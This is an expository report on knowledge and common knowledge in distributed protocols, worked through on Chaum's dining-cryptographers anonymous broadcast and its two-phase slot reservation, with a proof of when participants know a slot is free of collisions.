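# Common knowledge and individual knowledge in distributed protocols: who knows that a shared channel is free of collisions

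## What does it mean for a participant in a protocol to know something?

A distributed protocol is a set of rules that several parties follow while they exchange messages or share a medium. These parties are the protocol's *participants*, also called agents, processes, processors or stations. Each participant has its own memory and cannot look into anyone else's, so it has to choose its actions based on what it started with and what it has observed since. On a shared channel, a participant therefore cannot see whether another is about to send, and if two send in the same turn, they garble each other's messages.

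Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, can state such problems exactly. One participant may know a fact about the channel while the others do not, or all of them may know it. They may also have *common knowledge* of it, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. These differences matter in an anonymous broadcast protocol by the cryptographer David Chaum, in which participants request numbered turns, or *slots*, and then send their messages in them without revealing who sent what. A slot has a *collision* when two or more participants have requested it. In *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation*, Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden (2010) used a model checker, a program that tests a logical formula against every possible execution of a system, to find out when a participant can tell whether there is a collision. The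 conditions were more intricate than earlier writers on the protocol had noticed.

To get results like that, one needs a definition of knowing that works for machines.

### Runs, local states and indistinguishability

A *run* is one complete possible execution of a protocol, including what each participant wanted at the start, the coins it tossed, and the messages it sent and received. The protocol's rules determine the set of runs, together with assumptions about its surroundings, such as whether messages can get lost or how many participants may want to send. A situation, called a "point" in the technical literature, is a run plus a moment in that run.

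In every situation each participant has a *local state*, which consists of everything it has started with and observed so far. Two situations are *indistinguishable* to participant i if i has the same local state in both. The definition of individual knowledge then takes one line:

> K_i p ("participant i knows p") holds in a situation exactly when p is true in every situation that i cannot distinguish from it.

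Two participants share a single slot. Each has privately decided whether to request it (1 for yes, 0 for no) and has observed nothing about the other. The four possible situations are 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is participant 1's decision. Let p be collision freedom, which here means that at most one participant has requested the slot, so p is false only in 11.

Suppose the actual situation is 10, where participant 1 sends and participant 2 does not. Participant 1 cannot distinguish 10 from 11, where p (the slot is free of collisions) is false, so participant 1 does not know p, even though the sender could use that information. Participant 2 cannot distinguish 10 from 00, but p is true in both, so participant 2 knows p.

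A participant's knowledge depends on the other runs as well as the actual one, as Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden point out about the definition in general. If the rules barred participant 2 from requesting this slot, the situations 01 and 11 would disappear. Participant 1 would then know p, even though the digit in its memory would be the same.

### Knowledge that an analyst ascribes

This definition doesn't require a participant to think. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), the standard textbook, describes knowledge as an external notion that the designer or analyst of a system ascribes to its parts, which may include even a wire. The participant need not compute what it knows or be able to answer questions about it. It "knows" whatever must be true given its local state and the set of runs.

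Anything a participant knows in this sense is true. The actual situation is always among those that participant i cannot rule out, so if p holds in all of them, it holds in the actual one. Philosophers usually distinguish knowledge from belief by this property, since a belief can be false.

Under this definition, participants also know every logical consequence of what they know and every fact that holds throughout the system, such as the rules of the protocol. They know what they know and what they do not know. Philosophers have criticized several of these properties as an account of human knowledge, especially the last. Fagin and colleagues reply that there is no single right notion of knowledge and that different notions suit different applications.

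For protocols, the idealisation works well for showing that something cannot be done. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, observe that if participants cannot perform an action even when they know everything that follows from their complete histories, then in general they cannot perform it at all. The idealisation is less helpful for showing that something can be done, because a participant may "know" a fact that would take it a thousand years to work out. Halpern and Moses accept that the definition has to take account of a participant's computing power if knowledge is supposed to match what the participant can actually do.

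The definition of knowledge also depends on what a participant remembers. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden assume *perfect recall*, meaning that a participant's local state at time m is the full sequence of values, from time 0 to time m, of all the variables it can observe. The participant never loses an observation, and it can always tell how many steps have passed because the sequence grows by one entry per step. Alternatively, the local state could be just the current contents of the participant's memory. The participant could then forget, because it couldn't distinguish between two histories that leave the same contents in memory.

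Perfect recall suits an anonymous broadcast protocol because a security analyst wants to know the most that a curious participant could learn from what it has seen, and should not assume that the participant forgets any of it. Someone who wants the protocol to run as well as possible also should not let a participant overlook information it once had. Even with perfect recall, a participant can stop knowing a fact because the fact stops being true. In an example from Halpern and Moses, a participant with a clock no longer knows at four o'clock that it is three o'clock, but it does know that it once knew this.

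### From one participant to a group

"The group knows p" could mean several things. Halpern and Moses distinguish these:

- **Distributed knowledge, D p.** Someone who knew everything that each member knows would know p. Formally, p is true in every situation that no member can distinguish from the actual one.
- **Someone knows, S p.** K_i p holds for at least one member i.
- **Everyone knows, E p.** K_i p holds for every member i. Another name for this is mutual knowledge.
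- **E^k p**, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. E^1 p is E p, and E^(k+1) p means that everyone knows E^k p. So E^2 p says that everyone knows that everyone knows p.
- **Common knowledge, C p.** E^k p holds for every k.

They form an order of strength, where each level implies all those to its right:

> C p ⇒ … ⇒ E^(k+1) p ⇒ E^k p ⇒ … ⇒ E p ⇒ S p ⇒ D p ⇒ p

Each E level implies the one below it because whatever is known is true, so if everyone knows E^k p, then E^k p holds. S p implies D p because pooling information can only remove possibilities.

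Mutual knowledge of a fact requires only that everyone in a group knows it, even if nobody knows that anyone else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, but each thinks she is the only one who has heard.

The example of the two participants and their slot shows the same thing and is harder to dispute. In situation 10, collision freedom is distributed knowledge. Participant 2 also knows it individually, but participant 1 does not, so E p is false. In situation 00, where neither has requested the slot, both know p. But participant 1 cannot exclude 01, where participant 2 has requested the slot and cannot exclude 11. Participant 1 therefore does not know that participant 2 knows p, so E^2 p is false. The same reasoning applies with the roles swapped.

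These distinctions have practical uses. In a deadlock, where processes wait for each other in a circle, the processes often have distributed knowledge (D) that they are stuck although none of them individually knows it. A detection algorithm moves the fact from D to S, so that at least one process knows it. Halpern and Moses maintain that in a network of participants with separate memories, for every two neighbouring levels there is some task that can be done with the higher level but not with the lower. For the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals must attack together or not at all, common knowledge is enough, but E^k is not for any finite k.

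### Common knowledge as a chain

Nobody can check an infinite list of conditions one by one, but a second, equivalent definition lets us represent common knowledge in a diagram.

Make a dot for each situation, and join two dots by a line labelled i whenever participant i cannot distinguish them. E p is true in a situation if p is true at every dot that one line leads to. (Each dot also has lines to itself.) E^2 p is true if p holds at every dot within two steps, where the two lines may carry different labels, and an induction on k extends this to E^k p. Therefore:

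A statement p is common knowledge in a situation, written C p, exactly when p is true in every situation reachable from it by a finite chain of steps, each between two situations that some participant cannot tell apart.

One chain that ends in a collision is therefore enough to refute common knowledge of collision freedom. From 00, a line labelled 1 leads to 01, and from there a line labelled 2 leads to 11, where both participants have requested the slot. Such lines connect all four situations, so collision freedom is not common knowledge in any of them.

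Situation 11 can keep a fact from being common knowledge in situation 00, even though both participants can rule 11 out there, because participant 1 cannot rule out that participant 2 considers 11 possible. Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with a deck of three cards, A, B and C, from which two players draw one each. A player who holds A has only two deals to consider. But chains of such doubts connect all six deals, including those that both players know to be false, so the players have common knowledge only of what is true in all six (for instance, that if one of them holds B, the other holds A or C).

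In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann represents each person's information as a partition, a division of all possible states into cells. Each person learns only which of their cells contains the true state. To define common knowledge between two people, he merges any of their cells that overlap until no overlaps remain. An event is common knowledge if it covers the whole merged cell that contains the true state. Aumann proves that this definition is equivalent to the endless chain "1 knows that 2 knows that 1 knows".

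His paper uses an example with four states, a, b, c and d, to make a point about probabilities, but the example also shows that nested knowledge can be one-sided. Person 1 learns only whether the state is one of a and b or one of c and d. Person 2 learns only whether it is d. If the true state is a, both know that it is not d, and person 1 knows that person 2 knows this. But person 2 cannot exclude c, and in c person 1 could not exclude d. Person 2 therefore does not know that person 1 knows it is not d, so this fact is not common knowledge.

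One participant cannot know that p is common knowledge while another does not. All situations along a chain reach the same set of situations, so if C p holds in one of them, it holds in all of them, and every participant knows that it does. A participant may be unsure whether the others know p, but it always knows whether p is common knowledge.

The idea predates Aumann. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis in a 1967 technical report. The published version, *On the structure of shared awareness* (Friedell, 1969), models sentences of the form "A thinks B thinks…" and defines operators for complete consensus, or "common opinion". In the same year the philosopher David Lewis published *Convention*, which gave the first full philosophical account. Lewis introduced the term "common knowledge", but he was really writing about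 what people have reason to believe, and he later called the term unfortunate because there is no assurance that what it describes is knowledge, or even true. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses brought the concept to distributed computing in a 1984 conference paper, which they expanded for a journal in 1990. The citation for the prize they won for this work, the EATCS's *Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2009), credits them as the first to identify the role of common knowledge in distributed systems and describes their model of knowledge as essentially standard by then. Fagin and colleagues name both Halpern and Moses and Lehmann, who also published in 1984, as the first to apply knowledge and common knowledge to systems of many agents.

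### What a public announcement adds

The muddy children puzzle shows how people can learn something from hearing a fact they all already know. In a group of children, a few have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not its own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then asks repeatedly whether any of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The children all answer at the same time, tell the truth and reason perfectly.

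Suppose there are only two children, Alice and Bob, both muddy, and let m be the father's statement. Before he speaks, Alice sees Bob's mud and Bob sees Alice's, so both know m. But for all Alice knows, she is clean, in which case Bob would see no mud and would not know m. So E m holds but E^2 m does not.

Now the father says that somebody is muddy. Both children answer no to his first question, since each sees a muddy child who could be the only one. Alice can then reason that if she were clean, Bob would have seen her clean forehead, concluded that he was the muddy one, and answered yes straight away. He answered no, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way, and both say yes to the second question.

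Without the father's announcement, the children would have answered no every time he asked. Each child would say no to the first question whatever the state of the two foreheads, so neither would learn anything from the other's answer, and they would be in the same position for the second question. Alice's argument depends on her knowing that Bob knows m, which she learned from the announcement.

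The four dots are the possible situations (both muddy, only Alice, only Bob, neither), and a chain of two lines connects "both" to "neither". The announcement cuts "neither" off from the rest. The first round of noes cuts off the two situations with one muddy child, leaving only "both". With k muddy children, the group starts with E^(k−1) m and needs E^k m, and the father's statement gives them the stronger C m.

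The announcement has to be public to do this. If the father had told each child m in private, he would have achieved nothing. Fagin and colleagues also consider a variant in which he tells them privately, but every child has secretly planted a microphone on all the others. Each child then knows that all the others have heard the father, but m is still not common knowledge, because no child knows about the others' microphones. Alice and Bob could still solve the puzzle, since they need only E^2 m. Three muddy children would need E^3 m, which the microphones do not provide.

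A public announcement also creates common knowledge without anyone having to work through infinitely many inferences. It puts the children in a situation where m is true and all of them know they are in that situation, which yields every level of knowledge at once. It relies on earlier common knowledge that the children can see and hear, that nobody lies, and that everyone can follow the argument. In a protocol, the rules provide this earlier common knowledge. They hold in every run, so no chain can lead to a situation where they fail, and they are therefore common knowledge from the start.

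Before the announcement, Alice and Bob are in the same position as two participants who have both left a slot alone. If we replace "is muddy" with "has not requested the slot", then "at least one is muddy" becomes "at least one has not requested the slot", which means that there is no collision. The children see each other's digit while the participants see their own, but with two parties the diagram is the same. Both participants know that the slot is free of collisions, but neither knows that the other knows. A single trustworthy public announcement would make it common knowledge.

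### Shared memory and private information

In some systems, all levels of the hierarchy are equivalent. Halpern and Moses give the example of several processors that share a common memory, where each processor's knowledge depends only on the contents of that memory. If two situations look alike to one processor, they look alike to all of them, so the lines in the diagram no longer need labels. Any situation that can be reached by a chain of lines can also be reached by a single line, because all the situations in a chain have the same memory contents. D p, S p, E p, every E^k p and C p are therefore all true together or all false together, so anything one participant knows is common knowledge.

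Halpern and Moses note that when participants are connected by a network and each has its own memory, the levels of knowledge form a strict hierarchy, in which each level is stronger than the one below it.

A broadcast channel like Chaum's has features of both. All participants see the same results, as if reading them from a common memory, but each also remembers what it requested or sent. A fact that the shared results establish on their own is common knowledge, but if establishing it takes somebody's private memory, one participant may know it while another does not. The two participants with their single slot had no shared results, only a private digit each, so even when neither had requested the slot, both could know that it was free of collisions without either knowing that the other knew.

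## How does the two-phase broadcast protocol share a channel, and how do collisions arise?

Chaum's protocol gives its participants shared results without revealing who contributed what. It builds on a procedure that *The Dining Cryptographers Problem* (Chaum, 1988) introduces with a story. Three cryptographers are sitting down to dinner when the waiter tells them that someone has arranged to pay the bill anonymously. The payer is either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA). They want to know which, but if one of them is paying, the other two should not find out who.

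Each pair of neighbouring cryptographers tosses a coin behind a menu, so that only those two can see it. There are three coins, and each cryptographer sees two. Everyone then announces whether their two coins fell on the same side or on different sides, except that a payer announces the opposite of what they see. If the number of "different" announcements is odd, a cryptographer is paying; otherwise the NSA is.

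### One round in bits

The *exclusive-or* of several bits, written ⊕, is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If "same" is 0 and "different" is 1, each participant announces the exclusive-or of the two coins it sees and its own *contribution*, which is 1 if it is paying and 0 otherwise. Suppose participant 1 is paying, the coins between participants 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3 both show 1, and the coin between 3 and 1 shows 0.

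| Participant | Coins it sees | Contribution | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 = 1 |

The exclusive-or of the announcements is 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, so one of the three is paying. The coins don't affect this result because each coin enters exactly two announcements and x ⊕ x is always 0, which leaves only the exclusive-or of the contributions.

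Participant 3 still cannot tell who is paying, because it has not seen the coin between the other two. Given the announcements, participant 1 contributed the 1 if that coin shows 1, and participant 2 did if it shows 0. The coin is fair, so both are equally likely.

Chaum extends the procedure to any number of participants, where each pair may or may not share a coin. He proves that an observer who knows the announcements and some of the coins learns only whether the sum of a group's contributions is odd or even, as long as coins unknown to the observer link the whole group together. If the participants form a ring and each shares a coin with both neighbors, no member can work out another's contribution alone. However, two colluding members can expose someone who sits between them, since they know both of that person's coins. The participants also need new coins for every round, because reusing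 them would let a change in someone's announcement reveal a change in their contribution.

### Why a round has room for only one sender

The dinner guests assume that at most one of them is paying. If two were paying, their contributions would cancel and everyone would conclude that the NSA had paid.

Longer messages can collide in the same way. A participant sends a longer message one bit per round. If it sends 1011 while everyone else contributes zeros, the results are 1011. If another participant sends 0110 in the same rounds, everyone sees 1101, which is neither message. *Eluding Carnivores* (Sirer, Goel and colleagues, 2004) compares the channel to an Ethernet, where simultaneous transmissions also garble each other, except that here nobody can trace a transmission to its sender.

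Giving each participant a fixed slot would prevent collisions, but the slot would then identify the sender. To stay anonymous, a sender has to choose its slot at random, as van der Meyden (2016) explains in *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence*. Random choices can coincide, and they often do when there are few slots. If three participants each pick one of three slots, there are 27 equally likely outcomes. All three pick different slots in 6 of them, exactly two pick the same slot in 18, and all three pick the same slot in 3, so a collision occurs in seven cases out of nine. Chaum notes that if everyone reserves a slot each time, the number of slots has to grow with the square of the number of participants.

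### Reserving first, sending second

Colliding messages waste a lot of rounds if the messages are long. Chaum therefore suggests that senders first request slots, at a cost of one bit per slot, and only then transmit. He describes the idea in a few sentences. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden turned it into an exact protocol, at first for three participants and in a follow-up paper for any number n, with as many slots as participants. Each participant starts with a one-bit message and a slot request, which is a number from 0 to n (0 means that it does not want to send). The protocol then takes 2n rounds:

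1. **Reservation phase.** In round s, a participant contributes 1 if it requests slot s and 0 if it does not. The exclusive-or of these contributions is the *reservation result* of slot s.
2. **Transmission phase.** In round s, a participant that requested slot s contributes its message, unless it knows that the slot has a collision. Everyone else contributes 0. The exclusive-or is the *transmission result* of slot s.

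The reservation and transmission results form the *public record*, which is the same for all participants. The rule that a participant sends unless it knows of a collision is a design choice. A more cautious protocol could let a participant send only if it knows that there is no collision.

Suppose participant 1 requests slot 3 and has message 0, participant 2 requests nothing, and participant 3 requests slot 1 and has message 1. The reservation results are 1, 0, 1 and the transmission results are 1, 0, 0. The last two transmission results are both 0, but the reservation results show that nobody transmitted in slot 2, while the 0 in slot 3 is participant 1's message.

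In Chaum's sketch, whoever caused the i-th 1 among the reservation results sends in the i-th slot of the second phase, so a result of 0 takes no time in that phase. A system can therefore use many more reservation bits than it has senders without adding empty slots. In *Herbivore*, Goel, Robson and colleagues describe a system for anonymous communication over the Internet that uses this protocol within groups of at least 64 computers. They calculate that the best number of reservation bits is roughly the expected number of senders times the square root of the packet length. With three expected senders and packets of 10,000 bits, that makes 300 reservation bits, or 3% of one packet. Sirer and colleagues, who worked on the same system, knew of no earlier implementation of Chaum's idea.

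### Odd and even numbers of requests

A reservation result shows only whether the number of requests for a slot was odd or even. With three participants there are four cases:

| Requests for the slot | Reservation result | What happens in the transmission phase | Transmission result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nobody sends | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | One participant sends | Its message |
| 2 | 0 | Both hold back | 0 |
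| 3 | 1 | All three send | Exclusive-or of the three messages |

A participant that requested a slot and sees a 0 knows that there is a collision, because its request alone would have produced a 1. It holds back and tries again in a later run. A participant that did not request the slot cannot tell from the 0 whether two others collided or nobody requested it.

A three-way collision gives a 1, just as a single request does. The three participants have no reason to hold back, so they all transmit, and they can detect the collision only from the transmission result.

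### A collision that nobody discovers

Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden used their model checker to test whether every participant knows of every collision by the end of the protocol. The answer was no, and the program produced a run in which all three participants request slot 2 and all have message 1. Compare it with a run in which participant 1 is the only one to request a slot:

| Run | Reservation results | Transmission results |
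|---|---|---|
| All three request slot 2, each with message 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Only participant 1 requests slot 2, with message 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

Participant 1 has the same request and message in both runs and sees the same public record. It cannot tell the runs apart, so it does not know that there is a collision. The same argument applies to participants 2 and 3, each compared with a run in which only that participant sends. The protocol therefore does not guarantee even that participants find out about the collisions they are involved in.

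In every three-way collision of one-bit messages, at least one sender misses the collision, even if the messages are not all equal. A sender sees a transmission result that differs from its own message only if the other two messages differ from each other. At least two of the three one-bit messages must be the same, so whoever sent the remaining one notices nothing. If the messages are 1, 1 and 0, for instance, the transmission result is 0, so the two participants that sent a 1 discover the collision and the one that sent the 0 does not.

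This seems to conflict with the description of Herbivore. Goel and colleagues write that a collision between an even number of senders will be evident in the reservation phase, and that one between an odd number will occur in the transmission phase. In the transmission phase, senders compare the packet that comes back with the one they sent, and a mismatch reveals the collision. A reader would probably conclude that senders discover every collision in one phase or the other. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden consider it unclear whether Goel and colleagues meant to claim this.

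They also point out, in Herbivore's favour, that it attaches an MD5 checksum, a short string computed from the contents, to every packet. When different packets collide, the checksum in the garbled packet will almost certainly not match its contents, so Herbivore would detect most collisions between messages longer than a bit or so. Checksums do not help when three identical packets collide, because the exclusive-or of the three is another copy of the same packet, with a valid checksum. Chaum had already observed in 1988 that a collision goes undetected only when an odd number of identical messages coincide. In an earlier version of their paper, Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden conclude that the claim about detection should be stated as a probability.

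How much this matters depends on what people send. Three random 100-bit messages are identical with probability 2^−200, which is negligible. But Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden also mention a referendum in which participants announce their votes anonymously, where many messages would be the same. Three colliding "yes" votes would look like one. Senders could make identical messages improbable by attaching random bits to their votes, but they still would not *know* that they had avoided a collision, since one would remain possible.

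If the referendum's rules require all three participants to vote, everyone can infer from a single 1 among the reservation results that a collision has happened. Participant 1 would still not know whether it happened in slot 2 or whether the other two had both picked slot 1 or both picked slot 3.

### Why the analysis can ignore the coins

In each of the six rounds, participant 1 also sees two coins and everybody's announcements, which the comparison of the two runs left out. These might reveal the collision.

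In the reservation round for slot 2, all three participants contribute 1. Participant 1 cannot distinguish this run from an alternative in which participants 2 and 3 contribute 0, because participant 1 has not seen the coin that participants 2 and 3 share. If that coin had also landed the other way, it would have offset the change in each of their contributions, and participant 1 would have seen the same coins and heard the same announcements. The same argument applies to the transmission round.

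The follow-up paper, *Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2011), turns this observation into a general theorem. A trusted party that receives every participant's contribution over a private channel and announces only the exclusive-or can replace each round of coin tosses, in a protocol with any number of rounds and with other steps between them. The replacement does not change whether a statement about the participants' knowledge is true, even a statement such as "participant 1 knows that participant 2 knows that the slot is free". The theorem requires that the statement not refer to the coins or to individual announcements, and that the other steps of the protocol not use them.

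The proof matches situations in the two systems. If a participant that has heard only the exclusive-or considers another combination of contributions possible, the coins it has not seen can always be changed so that this combination produces the same announcements. The announcements therefore rule out no combination that the exclusive-or leaves open. Conversely, the announcements determine the exclusive-or, so they rule out every combination that it rules out.

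Logicians call this matching a *bisimulation*, and it makes the theorem work for knowledge about knowledge. In the diagrams of dots and labelled lines, every line in one system has a counterpart in the other, so we can match any chain of lines in one system, step by step, with a chain in the other. Common knowledge depends only on which dots such chains reach, so it too stays the same when the trusted party replaces the coins.

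The argument depends on who shares coins with whom. Suppose participant 2 shares a coin with each of the other two, but those two share none with each other. Participant 2 then sees every coin and can work out both of the other contributions, which it could not do from the exclusive-or alone. Chaum's condition for safety against a lone participant excludes this case by requiring that shared coins still link all the remaining participants after any one is removed. Three participants in a ring satisfy this condition.

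Leaving out the coins cut the time the model checker took to check the protocol's anonymity from 7,400 seconds to 18 with three participants. With four, the program ran out of memory when it tracked the coins but took 252 seconds when it didn't. The theorem also simplifies reasoning by hand, because a participant can work out everything it can know about the slots from its own request, its own message and the 2n bits of the public record.

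### What anonymity means for the whole protocol

Chaum's proof of anonymity covers a single round. In the two-phase protocol, participants hold back when they see a collision, so their behavior in later rounds depends on earlier results. This dependence could conceivably reveal something that no single round does. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden therefore checked anonymity for the complete protocol.

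An obvious requirement would be that no participant ever learns another's message, but this is too strong. If all three participants broadcast successfully and every message is 1, each of them knows the messages of the other two. The property they verified instead allows for this case. At the end of the protocol, for every participant i:

Participant i either knows that all the others have message 0, knows that they all have message 1, or doesn't know any other participant's message.

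The model checker confirmed this for three participants. A participant may learn which messages the others have between them, but cannot tell who has which message unless all the others have the same one.

This privacy guarantee is fairly modest. It rules out certainty about who sent what but would allow a participant to be 99% sure, whereas Chaum's result for a single round also covers probabilities. It also doesn't hide who took part. If all three reservation results are 1, each of the three participants must have requested a different slot, so everyone knows that everyone is sending. Finally, the guarantee holds only if participants keep their observations to themselves. Two of the three could pool their contributions, remove them from the results and read the third participant's message.

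## When does a participant know that a slot is free of collisions?

In some runs of the two-phase protocol, a participant can be certain that a slot is free of collisions. Seeing its own message come back intact is not enough, because this can happen even when the sender shared the slot with two others. Whether a participant can be certain depends on z, the number of slots whose reservation result is 0, and on what happened to the participant's own request.

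In their follow-up paper, Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden give an exact condition. At the end of the protocol, K_i(no collision in slot s) holds when at least one of these is true, and otherwise it does not:

- z is 0 or 1.
- z is 2, and participant i made no request.
- z is 2 or 3, and i requested a slot other than s, whose reservation result was 0.
- z is 2 or 3, and i requested a slot other than s, whose reservation result was 1 but whose transmission result differed from i's message.

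In the last two cases, participant i has noticed a collision in its own slot, and from this it can infer something about the other participants' slots. A slot that nobody requested also counts as free of collisions.

The model checker confirmed the condition for three, four and five participants, and Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden conjectured that it holds for every number of participants n. They expected that someone would have to prove this by hand, since a model checker handles one value of n at a time. When van der Meyden later used faster software to check a different statement about the same protocol, concerning when a participant knows that someone else is trying to send a 1, the program took 155 seconds for eight participants and did not finish within two hours for nine. Each participant starts with one of n + 1 possible requests and one of two messages, which makes 512 starting situations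 for three participants and about 11 billion for eight.

The conjecture is true and can be proved by counting alone. The follow-up paper uses counting to explain why the four conditions are sufficient, but it does not prove in general that they are the only ones. This report gives the argument for that half step by step below.

### Counting the participants

A slot with reservation result 1 has an odd number of requests, so at least one participant requested it. Each participant requests at most one slot, so the n − z slots with result 1 account for n − z different participants, and z participants remain. Some of these may have requested nothing, and others may have requested the same slot as another participant.

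If one more participant joins a slot, the number of requests there changes between odd and even, and the reservation result changes with it. If two more join, the result stays the same, so it does not reveal them. A *surplus pair* is two participants in a slot beyond the number its result requires. A slot with two or three requests has one surplus pair, and a slot with four or five has two. A slot has a collision exactly when it has a surplus pair.

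Every participant thus made no request, or is the one requester that a slot with result 1 must have, or belongs to a surplus pair. That gives an equation:

> z = (number of participants that made no request) + 2 × (number of surplus pairs)

For small z there are few ways to satisfy it:

| z | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone made a request and there is no collision |
| 1 | One participant made no request and there is no collision |
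| 2 | Two made no request and there is no collision, *or* everyone made a request and there is one surplus pair |
| 3 | Three made no request and there is no collision, *or* one made no request and there is one surplus pair |
| 4 | Four made no request and there is no collision, *or* two made no request and there is one surplus pair, *or* everyone made a request and there are two surplus pairs |

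If z is 0 or 1, every slot is free. All participants can see this from the public record, which makes it common knowledge.

If z is 2, there are two possible explanations, and a participant needs private information to tell which is true. A participant that made no request knows that not everyone made one, so there is no collision. A participant that noticed a collision in its own slot knows that the only surplus pair is in that slot, so all the other slots are free of collisions. But a participant whose request seems to have succeeded cannot tell which explanation is true, because its observation is consistent with both.

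If z is 3, a participant can no longer infer that a slot is free of collisions from having made no request, because both explanations include somebody who made none. A participant that has noticed a collision still knows that the other slots are free of collisions, because there is only one surplus pair to place. If z is 4, there may be a second pair, so even a participant that has noticed a collision cannot know that any other slot is free of them.

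The same reasoning can be put as a single rule. Start with the z participants that remain after each slot with result 1 has taken one, and subtract those that i can account for privately:

| Participant i's experience | Further participants accounted for | Still unaccounted for | Knows the other slots are free when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its request seems to have succeeded | 0 | z | z ≤ 1 |
| It made no request | 1 (itself) | z − 1 | z ≤ 2 |
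| It noticed a collision in its own slot | 2 | z − 2 | z ≤ 3 |

A participant knows that the other slots are free of collisions exactly when at most one participant is unaccounted for. If its request seems to have succeeded, the same threshold applies to its own slot. If it made no request, "the other slots" means all slots.

The 2 in the last row is correct for both ways of noticing a collision. If i requested a slot and saw a 0, that slot contains i and at least one other participant, and the first count included none of them. If i saw a 1 but then got back the wrong message, the slot contains at least three participants, and the first count included one of them.

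The follow-up paper gives the number of other slots with result 1 as n − 3 or n − 4 when i notices a collision in the reservation phase, but it should be n − 2 or n − 3. The printed numbers are correct for a collision that i notices in the transmission phase, and the conclusion is correct in both cases.

### Every case with three participants

Three participants with four options each (no request, or slot 1, 2 or 3) can make their requests in 64 ways. These fall into seven groups:

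| Requests | Ways | z | Who knows that which slots are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different slots | 6 | 0 | Everyone, for all slots |
| Two different slots, one participant without a request | 18 | 1 | Everyone, for all slots |
| One request | 9 | 2 | The two without a request, for all slots; the sender, for none |
| No requests | 1 | 3 | Nobody, for any slot |
| Two in the same slot, the third in another | 18 | 2 | The two that collided, for the other slots; the third, for none |
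| Two in the same slot, the third without a request | 9 | 3 | The two that collided, for the other slots; the third, for none |
| All three in the same slot | 3 | 2 | Those that notice the collision, for the other slots; anyone that does not, for none |

There is no collision in 34 of the 64 cases, and everyone knows this in 24 of those 34. In nine of the other ten, only one participant is sending. The two silent participants know that its slot is free of collisions, because a collision in a slot with result 1 would require all three participants to request it, and each silent participant knows that it did not. The sender cannot rule out that both of the others requested the same slot.

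In the remaining case, nobody wants to send, and everyone is less certain than when the channel is busy. All three reservation results are 0, so each participant has to allow that the other two may have collided somewhere.

The table agrees with the condition that Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden found in their earlier paper on three participants. They asked when i knows slightly more, namely that somebody is using slot s and that there is no collision in it. Their final formula has several overlapping parts, but it simplifies to the condition that slot s has reservation result 1 and either another slot also has result 1 or i did not request s. With n = 3, the counting rule gives the same answer for every slot with result 1.

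### Why no other information helps

For a proof that covers every n, both directions need checking.

Suppose first that i has accounted for all but at most one participant. A collision in another slot would require a surplus pair there, with both members unaccounted for, so it is impossible. The same is true of i's own slot if its request seems to have succeeded, because a collision there would require two participants besides i. So i knows that these slots are free of collisions.

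Now suppose that at least two participants are unaccounted for. Pick any slot s, except i's own if i has noticed a collision there. We can construct a run that i cannot distinguish from the actual one and in which s has a collision:

1. Leave i's request and message as they are.
2. If i has noticed a collision, fill its slot accordingly. If the reservation result was 0, add one other participant. If it was 1, add two others, one with message 0 and one with message 1, so that i's message comes back reversed.
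3. In every other slot with result 1, place one participant whose message equals the slot's transmission result.
4. Place two of the remaining participants in slot s and give both the message 0. Everyone else makes no request.

After step 3, the number of participants left is z if i's request seems to have succeeded, z − 1 if i made no request, and z − 2 if i noticed a collision. By assumption this number is at least two, so step 4 is always possible.

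The new run has the same public record as the actual one before step 4, and step 4 does not change it. Adding two requests preserves the parity of the number of requests, so the reservation result of s stays the same. If that result is 0, the pair do not transmit and the transmission result is 0, as before. If it is 1, they transmit, and their equal messages cancel. Participant i therefore has the same local state in both runs. Since s has a collision in one of them, i does not know that s is free.

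The construction assumes that a participant transmits whenever its slot has reservation result 1, but the protocol's rule is that it transmits unless it *knows* of a collision. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden verified that the two rules are equivalent for three, four and five participants, but a general proof cannot rely on this result.

Steps 1 to 3 fill this gap as well. A participant that requested a slot and saw a 0 knows of a collision. Now suppose it saw a 1 and its turn to transmit has just come. There is a possible run in which it is alone in its slot, each other slot with result 1 has one requester, and nobody else made a request. If participants in all earlier slots have transmitted exactly when their reservation result was 1, we can choose the requesters' messages in this run to reproduce every transmission result so far. The participant then cannot tell this run from the actual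 one, so it does not know of a collision and transmits. The argument works for the first slot, where there are no earlier transmissions, and by induction for every later slot.

Stopping after step 3 also shows that a participant can never know that another participant's slot has a collision. At that stage there is no collision except in i's own slot, and there only if i has noticed one. A participant therefore either knows that another slot is free or does not know whether it is.

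The proof leaves out the coins and the individual announcements, as Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden's theorem about the trusted party allows.

### What the transmission phase adds

A participant learns most of what it can know about collisions by the end of the reservation phase. By then it knows z and whether it made a request, and if an even number of participants have collided, they know that too. After that, it can learn more only from the transmission result of its own slot. Bits in other slots rule nothing out, because a single sender could have produced any of them.

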